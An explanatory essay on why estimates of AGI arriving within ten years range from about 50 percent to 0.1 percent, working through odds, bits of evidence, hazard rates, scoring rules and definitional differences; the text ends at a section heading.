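# A 50 Percent and a 0.1 Percent Chance of AGI Within a Decade: What Separates the Two Estimates and Why the Gap Matters

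## The disagreement and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level. Researchers, forecasters and company heads have tried for years to estimate when it will arrive, and they still disagree widely. Some informed people put the chance of AGI within ten years at about 50 percent, while others put it at 0.1 percent or lower.

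Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gave the higher figure in mid-2025. In *The Big Interview*, a WIRED series, he put "maybe 50% chance" on AGI, as DeepMind defines it, within five to ten years. The lower figure appeared a few months later on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) argued that AGI had essentially no chance of arriving within seven years, meaning significantly less than 0.1 percent, and compared this to the chance that Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, had of winning the US presidency in 2024. Three weeks later, Yarrow Bouchard repeated the estimate in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), this time as significantly less than 1 in 1,000 before the end of 2032. A later comment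 on the same forum put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Because that window is about ten years long, the comment is easier to compare with Hassabis's 50 percent than Bouchard's seven-year figure is.

### Credence, odds, likelihood ratio and calibration

There are no past arrivals of AGI from which to calculate a frequency, so all of these figures are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone who is 90 percent sure they locked the front door has a credence of 0.9, even though the door is either locked or not. A housemate who remembers hearing the key turn can reasonably have a higher credence.

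Odds express the same belief as the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A commuter who expects to miss one train in five has a 20 percent credence that they will miss today's train, which gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. A credence of 50 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and 0.1 percent to odds of 1 to 999.

Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. Suppose a caller thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that a friend is away, which is odds of 1 to 3, and then notices that the friend's car is gone. When the friend is away, the car is missing nine times out of ten. When the friend is at home, it is missing three times out of ten, because a relative borrows it. The missing car is therefore three times more probable if the friend is away than if the friend is in. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and the rule for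 revising the belief (Bayes' rule, in its odds form) is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The caller's odds rise from 1:3 to 3:3, a credence of 50 percent. If the relative borrowed the car so often that it was missing nine times out of ten in either case, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the empty driveway would not change the caller's credence.

With AGI, the hard part is finding the ratio. Nobody has records comparing how fast AI systems improve when AGI is ten years away with how fast they improve when it is fifty years away. People have to use their judgment, so two people can look at the same new model and multiply their odds by quite different numbers.

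Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such claims turn out true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Very small probabilities are especially hard to check. If someone gives 100 unrelated events a 0.1 percent chance each and none of them happens, the forecasts look well calibrated. But if each event really had a 1 percent chance, there would still be about a 37 percent chance that none of them happened (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

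So people look instead at how forecasters have done on other questions. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. That record is good evidence that they are well calibrated on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but weaker evidence about one that may not resolve until 2050.

### The spread of estimates

Many people's estimates fall between these two. In late 2018, the researcher Tobias Baumann argued on the Effective Altruism Forum against a view then common there, that AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Baumann put the chance at no more than 1 to 2 percent, which was a skeptical position at the time but is at least ten times Bouchard's estimate. The ten-year period ends at the end of 2028.

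The most detailed evidence on views between the two estimates comes from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, assuming it does. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

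The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive, the same expert gave a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2039 is therefore the product of the two answers, 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or roughly 20 percent. Their chance by spring 2036, ten years after the survey, must be somewhat lower. The same multiplication gives about 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent between those years, probably in the later 2050s.

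These products are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose the first member of a three-person panel gives a 90 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 10 percent chance that it arrives by 2039. The second member gives 80 and 60 percent, and the third gives 30 and 25 percent. The medians are 80 and 25 percent, and their product is 20 percent. But the members' individual products are 9, 48 and 7.5 percent, with a median of 9 percent. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer when panelists fall in the same order on both questions, so that whoever is most confident of AGI this century also expects it soonest. A real panel seems likely to come close to that order, in which case 20 percent is a fair estimate.

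In Wave 8, experts forecast the longest software task that an AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the rise that the median expert expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks. This is little direct evidence about 2039, but the same panel might well give earlier dates today.

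Estimates of 50 percent or more come from several kinds of source, including Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that nearly 2,000 Metaculus responses in February 2026 gave an average 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. In 2020, the site's median was 50 years away, but in the year before February 2026, both dates moved two years later. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition of AGI too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, and an AI could do most office work without them.

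Higher figures come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The main milestone in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, is an "automated coder", a system so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead got a 70 percent chance of this by January 2030 from the group's model, and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. The AI Futures Project reports that he thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI could also replace the engineers, so Halstead's chance of AGI by January 2035 can be no higher than 80 percent.

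Three months later the group sharply revised its forecast, largely in response to an estimate from METR. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speedup. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. That covers only the first fourteen months of a ten-year window, so the group's ten-year figures must be at least this high and are presumably a good deal higher. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. Someone who shares the group's view of the technology but expects governments or companies to slow development would give a lower number.

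Other close observers think the group has gone too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully take over AI research in 2027 at not far below 50 percent, and worries that some people are overreacting. Ramez Naam disagrees more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), citing data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam argues that on real work the systems fall well short of what benchmarks and short-timeline forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. But Naam gives no probability for AGI, and someone who doubts a 2027 date could still put the chance of AGI by 2036 far above 0.1 percent.

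Hassabis has also shortened his timeline since the 50 percent remark. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported in May that he thought AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier dates, so the size of the shift is unclear. He attached no probability to the October date, and Tom's Guide reports that he acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously. Both facts make his October statement hard to compare with a forecaster's percentage.

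| Who | When | What has to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the Effective Altruism Forum | 2025–26 | Anyone creates an AGI | End of 2035 | Much less than 0.01% |
| Bouchard | October and November 2025 | AI that learns as quickly and efficiently as people do | End of 2032 | Significantly less than 0.1% |
| Tobias Baumann | Late 2018 | AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can | Late 2028 | At most 1–2% |
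| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2039 | Roughly 20% |
| Metaculus, reported by 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 | 50% |
| Hassabis, in *The Big Interview* | Mid-2025 | AGI as DeepMind defines it | 2030 to 2035 | "Maybe" 50% |
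| Hassabis, reported by Tom's Guide | October 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 | None given |
| Halstead, in the AI Futures Project update | August 2026 | AI replaces software engineers at the leading AI company (short of AGI) | January 2035 | 80% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work, if nobody slows development | End of 2027 | 35–65% |

The lowest figures in the table are also mostly older than the highest. Bouchard wrote a year before the AI Futures Project's November update, and in the last three months of that year Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace human AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. News that arrived in between may therefore explain some of the gap between the rows, but it cannot explain all of it, because Hassabis and Bouchard gave their figures within months of each other.

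The disagreement raises several questions. How much evidence would it take to move a person from 50 percent to 0.1 percent, or the reverse? How much of the gap would remain if everyone used the same definition of AGI and the same deadline? What must a person believe about AI, and about how technologies develop, to arrive at each number, and can anyone know enough to justify either one? Which events short of AGI might favor one side well before the deadline? And what should people do with their own estimate when they learn that equally informed others disagree with them this much?

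In 2018, a reader of Baumann's post asked what anyone would do differently about AI if the probability were 10 percent rather than 1 or 2 percent. If the answer is nothing, the reader suggested, the difference between the estimates is rather meaningless. The gap is now far wider, and people on both sides of it can still end up supporting the same action.

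## How far apart the two numbers are

The distance between 50 percent and 0.1 percent depends on the scale. As probabilities, the first is 500 times the second (0.5 ÷ 0.001). If a project is useful only when AGI arrives within ten years, its expected benefit is therefore 500 times as large under the higher estimate.

### Odds and bits

As odds, the two numbers are 1 to 1 and 1 to 999, so they differ by a factor of 999. This ratio matters for evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

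1/999 × 999 = 1/1

To reach 50 percent, a person at 0.1 percent therefore needs evidence that is, in total, 999 times more probable if AGI will arrive within ten years than if it will not. Equally strong evidence in the other direction takes a person from 50 percent down to 0.1 percent.

Large ratios like this are easier to handle in bits. One bit of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds. Ten bits multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, so a factor of 999 is just under ten bits (log₂ 999 ≈ 9.96). Ten successive doublings of the odds raise a credence of 0.1 percent to about 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3, 6, 11, 20, 34 and 51 percent. The first five doublings add about three percentage points, and the last five add more than 47. Measured in bits, a skeptic who moves from 0.1 to 3 percent has covered about half the distance to 50 percent.

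| Credence | Odds | Factor from 50 percent | Bits from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 999 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 99 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 999 | 10.0 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 9,999 | 13.3 |

Most people would want very strong evidence before they called themselves 99.9 percent sure that AGI will arrive within ten years, and someone who starts at even odds needs evidence just as strong to reach 0.1 percent. Either move takes more than three times as many bits as going from 50 to 90 percent. A skeptic can reply that even odds are the wrong place to start, since most inventions that people can imagine do not arrive in any given decade. If the right starting point is 0.1 percent, reaching 50 percent takes ten bits of evidence.

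Measuring the gap in odds also changes which estimates look moderate. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20 percent. In percentage points, that is closer to 0.1 percent (19.9 points away) than to 50 percent (30 points away). In odds, it is closer to 50 percent (a factor of 4, or two bits) than to 0.1 percent (a factor of about 250, or eight bits). Some estimates are even lower than 0.1 percent. A forum comment under *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, which is more than 13 bits from even odds.

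Ten bits of evidence can come from ten findings that each double the odds, five that each quadruple them, or one with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one takes the earlier evidence into account. If ten companies copy the same technique and announce similar results in the same month, the second announcement adds little to the first, and the tenth adds almost nothing.

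Small differences in judgment can also produce a gap this large if they repeatedly go in the same direction. Suppose two people both start at 3 percent, or odds of about 1 to 32, and then follow the same ten developments in AI. One thinks each development is 1.41 times more probable if AGI is near. The other thinks each is 1.41 times more probable if AGI is far off, perhaps because they see it as another success of a method that cannot lead to AGI. Neither ratio is extreme, but 1.41^10 is about 31, so the first person ends at about 50 percent and the second at about 0.1 percent.

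### What each number means per year

A ten-year probability can also be turned into a hazard rate, the chance per year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If that chance, h, is the same every year, the probability of getting through ten years without AGI is (1 − h)^10. For the two forecasts:

(1 − h)^10 = 0.5, so h = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percent a year

(1 − h)^10 = 0.999, so h = 1 − 0.999^(1/10) ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 percent a year

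If AGI has a 6.7 percent chance of arriving each year, it has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years. The mean wait is longer, about 14 years, because the cases where AGI takes many decades raise the average. At 0.01 percent a year, the mean wait is close to 10,000 years.

If the yearly chance of AGI never changes, a 0.1 percent chance within a decade implies an expected wait of about 10,000 years. Few skeptics would say they expect to wait that long, and they can reject the assumption that the yearly chance stays constant. But then they need some explanation of when and why it will rise.

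Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar result without assuming a constant rate. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much time, labor and computing power had gone into AI research since 1956, and that nobody had yet built AGI. In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial that might succeed. The first year's chance is 1/X, and the estimated chance falls a little with every failure, because each failure suggests that the problem is harder. After n failed years, the chance of success within the next m years is:

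m / (X − 1 + n + m)

With X = 300, Davidson's central choice, and 64 failed years to the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 percent. Davidson also gave weight to versions that count researchers and computing power, which raised his overall estimate to 8 percent.

X has to be about 10,000 to give a 0.1 percent chance for the ten years from the end of 2026 (10/10,079 ≈ 0.1 percent). The model gives roughly a 50 percent chance of success within the first X years, so someone who reaches 0.1 percent this way must think it was reasonable in 1956 to expect AGI research to need something like 10,000 years. Davidson thought values of X above 3,000 would be hard to defend, given how long other ambitious technologies took.

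Davidson's model leaves out everything people know about how AI works and what it can do. Davidson notes that someone who believes they can measure how far away AGI is, and how fast the field is approaching it, might use that to defend a very low estimate. So 70 years of failure cannot support an estimate of 0.1 percent without claims about the technology itself.

### Fitting the next decade to the rest of the century

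Many people who doubt that AGI is near still expect it this century. Suppose a skeptic accepts the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 but gives only a 0.1 percent chance for the ten years to the end of 2036. These two numbers determine the average hazard rate for the remaining 64 years.

The chance of reaching the end of 2036 without AGI is 0.999, and the chance of reaching 2100 without it is 0.2. The chance of getting from 2036 to 2100 without AGI, once 2036 has passed, is therefore 0.2 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.2. Then:

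(1 − h)^64 = 0.2, so h = 1 − 0.2^(1/64) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percent a year

That is about 250 times the skeptic's 0.01 percent a year for the first decade. The two forecasts are consistent, but anyone who holds both must expect the yearly chance of AGI to rise by that factor, on average, after 2036.

Real forecasts show how unusual that is. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks, in which one question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave 1 percent by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100. The tournament's experts gave 3, 45.5 and 85 percent. The same calculation turns these forecasts into yearly chances:

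| Forecast | Yearly chance at first | Average yearly chance after that, to 2100 | Later chance ÷ earlier chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% by 2036 and 80% by 2100 | 0.01% (to 2036) | 2.5% | about 250 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.13% (to 2030) | 1.9% | about 15 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% (to 2030) | 2.6% | about 7 |
| Median expert on the 2026 panel | 1.7% (to 2039) | 2.2% | about 1.3 |
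| Davidson's central estimate (8% by 2036, 20% by 2100) | 0.5% (to 2036) | 0.2% | about 0.4 |

The 2022 superforecasters are the closest match to the imagined skeptic, because they were skeptical about AGI in the near future but fairly confident about it this century. Their yearly chance of AGI rises about 15-fold. These figures are medians from about 30 people, some of whom may have expected a much steeper rise. Davidson's yearly chance falls, because in that model each year without AGI is evidence that the problem is harder.

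A missing discovery could justify a 250-fold rise in the yearly chance of AGI. Some teams in the 2022 tournament gave this kind of reason. Hadshar quotes one that cited experts who think current methods will not lead to AGI and that "some other fundamental breakthrough is necessary". Suppose the experts are right, the breakthrough has a 2.6 percent chance of coming in any given year, and turning it into AGI takes 12 years of engineering. AGI then cannot arrive before 2039, but its chance of arriving by 2100 is about 80 percent. The forecast is coherent even though the yearly chance rises from zero to 2.6 percent.

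But the skeptic has to be very sure of the details. With those numbers, the breakthrough has a 23 percent chance of coming by the end of 2036. To keep the total from exceeding 0.1 percent, the chance that the engineering then goes faster than expected and finishes before the end of 2036 must be below about 1 in 230 (0.23 ÷ 230 = 0.001). Even that limit leaves no room for the possibility that the breakthrough is unnecessary, or that somebody has already published it and nobody has noticed what it can do.

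Assuming that AGI needs many breakthroughs also does not lower the estimate in Davidson's model, which treats AGI as a set of separate problems that researchers must all solve. With several problems, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. Davidson kept the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed, so that adding problems changed only the timing. With a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 1.5 percent for one problem, 2.1 percent for two and 2.9 percent for a hundred. Adding problems made AGI by 2036 slightly more likely because it moved probability out of the early decades, which have already passed.

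The result depends on not knowing how many of the problems remain. Under the model's assumptions, researchers may already have solved 99 of the hundred. A very low probability for the next decade requires the further claim that several important problems are still unsolved and will stay that way for years. People dispute this claim about the present state of AI research.

The skeptic could instead give up the 80 percent estimate. If the yearly chance stays at 0.01 percent until 2100, the chance of AGI this century is about 0.7 percent. That view is consistent, but a skeptic who holds it disagrees with the panel about the whole century as well as the next ten years.

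The same test applies to a person at 50 percent. If they also give 80 percent by 2100, then the chance of reaching 2100 without AGI, given none by 2036, is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. That implies a yearly chance of AGI of 1.4 percent after 2036, about a fifth of the 6.7 percent before it. They could reasonably expect such a drop if they believe that today's methods and spending will either produce AGI fairly soon or run into a limit, since ten years without AGI would then suggest that the limit was real. Their yearly chance changes by a factor of about five, compared with 250 for the skeptic, so they have much less to explain.

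### Scoring the two forecasts

Once the ten years are over, a scoring rule can grade both forecasts. Two rules are common, and a lower score is better on both.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

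The logarithmic score, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, one who gave it 1/4 loses two, and one who gave it 1/8 loses three.

| Forecast | Log score if AGI arrives | Log score if it does not | Brier score if AGI arrives | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
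| 0.1% | 9.97 bits | 0.0014 bits | 0.998 | 0.000001 |

The 50 percent forecaster gets the same middling score whether or not AGI arrives. The 0.1 percent forecaster gets a nearly perfect score if AGI does not arrive and a terrible one if it does.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, so each of the two expects to beat the other. The skeptic expects to lose about 0.01 bits on average and expects the 50 percent forecaster to lose 1 bit. The 50 percent forecaster expects to lose 1 bit and expects the skeptic to lose about 5 (half of 9.97, plus a negligible amount).

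The Brier score can never exceed 1, so if AGI arrives, forecasts of 0.1 percent and one in a million both score about 1. Under the log score, which has no upper limit, the first loses about 10 bits, the second loses about 20, and a forecast of exactly zero loses infinitely many.

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecast looks better to a third person. Someone who thinks the real chance is 20 percent expects the skeptic's log score to be about 0.2 × 9.97 ≈ 2 bits, which is worse than the other forecaster's 1 bit. But they expect the skeptic's Brier score to be about 0.2 × 0.998 ≈ 0.2, which is better than the other forecaster's 0.25. The two rules rank the forecasts in opposite orders for anyone whose own credence lies between about 10 and 25 percent. This happens because Brier scores reflect distance in probability, and 20 percent is closer to 0.1 percent than to 50 percent, while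 log scores reflect how improbable the forecaster considered the actual outcome. The log score is the one to use for measuring how strongly an outcome counts as evidence, because the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the likelihood ratio in bits.

### What arrival or non-arrival would show

Suppose an observer thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be the one who understands AI better. If AGI arrives within the ten years, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500 in favor of the 50 percent forecaster, and the observer should become 99.8 percent confident in that forecaster. If AGI does not arrive, the ratio is 0.999 ÷ 0.5, or about 2, in favor of the skeptic, and the observer's confidence in the skeptic should rise from 50 percent to 67 percent.

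AGI's arrival within the decade would nearly settle the dispute, but a decade without it would change little. If both forecasters repeated their numbers at the start of every decade, nine decades without AGI would count as heavily against the 50 percent forecaster (2^9 = 512) as its arrival in the first decade would against the 0.1 percent forecaster.

Past years without AGI have the same slow effect. In one of Davidson's examples, a person in 1956 gives equal weight to two models, one with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 and the other with 1 in 1,000. By 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the weights have moved only to 39 percent for the first model and 61 percent for the second. The chance of those 64 years passing without AGI was 61 percent under the first model and 94 percent under the second, so the outcome was not very surprising under either.

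Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum argue that even a 2 percent chance of AGI within a decade deserves attention. One skeptic there objected that such a claim is unfalsifiable, because even if the decade went just as someone at 0.002 percent would expect, a person who had said 2 percent, or 20, or even 60, could still think they had been right.

If a decade passes without AGI, the objection is nearly correct for an estimate of 2 percent. That outcome favors 0.002 percent over 2 percent by a ratio of 0.99998 ÷ 0.98, or 1.02, which is almost no evidence. The ratio is larger for higher estimates, at 1.25 against 20 percent, 2.5 against 60 percent, and 100 against 99 percent. Someone who had said 60 percent could still think they had been right, but they would have some reason to doubt it. Someone who had said 99 percent would have to admit that something had gone badly wrong.

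The objection leaves out the possibility that AGI does arrive within the decade, which would favor 2 percent over 0.002 percent by 1,000 to 1. So the choice between the two numbers is testable, although AGI arriving would be much more informative than AGI not arriving. Strictly speaking, a single event can't falsify either number, because any probability between 0 and 1 leaves both outcomes logically possible.

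The objection does identify a practical problem. If the skeptics are right, the decade will almost certainly end without AGI, and people who gave low or middling probabilities will have little reason to concede. The skeptics could be right for decades and gain only one bit of evidence per decade against someone who keeps saying 50 percent, unless the two sides also disagree about something that will be settled sooner.

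## How much of the gap comes from the question asked

Two people who expect the same future can still give different probabilities of AGI, because they may define the term differently, have different deadlines in mind, or use the numbers differently. If these differences accounted for all ten bits between 50 percent and 0.1 percent, the two sides would disagree only about words.

### What counts as AGI

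Bouchard's October 2025 forum post defines AGI by how it thinks and learns. The system must learn from as few examples as a person does, make no more mistakes, and handle unfamiliar problems and produce new ideas just as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a definition based on the work an AI can do, regardless of how it learned to do it.

| Whose definition | What the AI must do | Limit on cost | Who decides |
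|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard, October 2025 | Match people in learning from few examples, reliability, adaptability and originality | None | Nobody named |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | Have all the cognitive capabilities that people have | None | Nobody named |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the human cost | A majority of the panel |
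| 2022 forecasting tournament | Convince Nick Bostrom that it is AGI | Up to Bostrom | Bostrom |

An AI could meet the panel's definition of AGI but not Bouchard's. Suppose companies trained an AI on millions of legal documents until it outperformed most lawyers, and trained it just as heavily for every other office job. If it still needed thousands of games to learn a board game that a child picks up in one afternoon, Bouchard would not call it AGI. He would accept an AI that learned like a person but cost ten times a worker's salary to run, which the panel's definition would exclude.

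Definitions of AGI can also differ in how reliable they require an AI to be. Bouchard gives the example of a task that people do correctly 99.999 percent of the time. An AI that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and cannot catch its own mistakes will finish a 1,000-step job without an error only about 37 percent of the time (0.999^1000). At 99.999 percent per step, it will succeed about 99 percent of the time.

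Even a single survey can contain two definitions. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute says its AGI question is about AI that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI that beat nine out of ten radiologists but not the best ones would meet the 90th-percentile definition but not the one in the footnote.

The panel and Bostrom questions have a practical advantage, because someone's verdict will eventually settle them. But forecasters then have to predict what the judges will decide as well as how the technology will develop, and this can bring their answers closer together than their beliefs about AGI. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI a 0.1 percent chance by 2036 but thinks there is a 3 percent chance that most panelists will wrongly declare that it exists. The skeptic should then answer the panel's question with about 3 percent. Someone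 who gives AGI a 50 percent chance but expects the panel to take years to agree would answer below 50 percent.

### One forecaster, three probabilities

Suppose a forecaster sees four possible states of AI at the end of 2036 and gives each a probability:

| State of AI at the end of 2036 | Probability | Chance that Bostrom has affirmed AGI | Meets the panel's definition | Meets Bouchard's definition |
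|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, but needs close supervision in most occupations | 40% | 5% | No | No |
| Does most office work well, but falls short of strong professionals in some occupations | 30% | 70% | No | No |
| Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every office job at an acceptable cost, but needs far more examples than people do | 26% | 90% | Yes | No |
| Does all of that and also learns, adapts and invents as well as people | 4% | 100% | Yes | Yes |

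The forecaster gives a probability of 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 1, or about 50 percent, that Bostrom will say AGI has arrived. The same forecast gives AGI a 26 + 4 = 30 percent chance under the panel's definition and a 4 percent chance under Bouchard's. Switching from Bostrom's standard to Bouchard's therefore lowers the odds from about 1:1 to 1:24 without any change in the forecaster's beliefs. This accounts for about 4.6 of the ten bits separating the two estimates and leaves a factor of about 42 unexplained.

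Different assumptions would let the definition explain more of the gap. To keep 30 percent under the panel's definition but reach 0.1 percent under Bouchard's, the forecaster would have to believe that an AI that meets the panel's definition has only a 1 in 300 chance of also learning like a person by the deadline. That is hard to defend, because AI research is an office job, and an AI that outperformed most AI researchers could work on learning from fewer examples. If the chance is 1 in 50, the forecaster gets 0.6 percent under Bouchard's definition. The definition then explains more than seven bits of the gap, but 0.6 percent is still six times the lower estimate.

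These calculations also assume that the person who estimates 50 percent uses a loose definition of AGI, but Hassabis does not. In August 2025, he described AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Those include learning from a few examples, so his definition is close to Bouchard's, and the difference in definitions probably explains very little of the gap between their estimates.

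The difference between their deadlines matters even less. Bouchard's estimate covers about seven years and Hassabis's up to ten. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a 50 percent chance within ten years implies a 38 percent chance within seven, and those two figures differ by less than one bit.

### What surveys show about wording

Surveys can measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Some researchers forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than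 human workers. Both definitions include physical work and concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone uses it.

The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, by 2047, but a 50 percent chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecasts should therefore put full automation at about the same date as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier.

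Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the answers that researchers gave when asked directly for the probability within ten years:

| Milestone within ten years | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 0% | 10% | 18.3% | 50% |
| Full automation of labor | 0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10% |

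The odds implied by the two means differ by a factor of about 3.5, or slightly less than two bits. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. The group asked about full automation had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name one of the last occupations machines would be able to take over. Thinking about hard cases may have lowered their estimates. Only the other group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

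Asking for a date instead of a probability also changes the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers how likely each milestone was within a set number of years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 34 years away among those who gave probabilities and 17 years away among those who gave dates. In Adamczewski's figures, the median researcher who gave dates put a 50 percent chance at 20 years, while the median researcher who gave a probability for 20 years said 30 percent, a difference of a little over one bit.

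Wording clearly matters, but these effects are much smaller than ten bits. The table also shows how much people disagree when the wording is the same. For high-level machine intelligence, at least 15 percent of the researchers put the ten-year chance at zero, and at least 15 percent put it at 50 percent or more. Some of the zeros were probably rounded, and some researchers may have read the definition differently. Still, a gap like the one between Bouchard and Hassabis appeared among people who answered the same question.

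The choice of respondents also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate survey in which half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The AI researchers' combined forecast for a milestone with the same name did not reach 50 percent until 2047.

The researchers' dates are three years old, so they are better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of what researchers expect today. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, according to its *FAQ*, and in October 2025 it listed the results as coming soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey is more recent, but its AGI question used only one definition. Adamczewski also found that the forecasts for tasks had received much more publicity than those for occupations, so people who know the AI Impacts survey from the news have mostly seen the earlier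 dates.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

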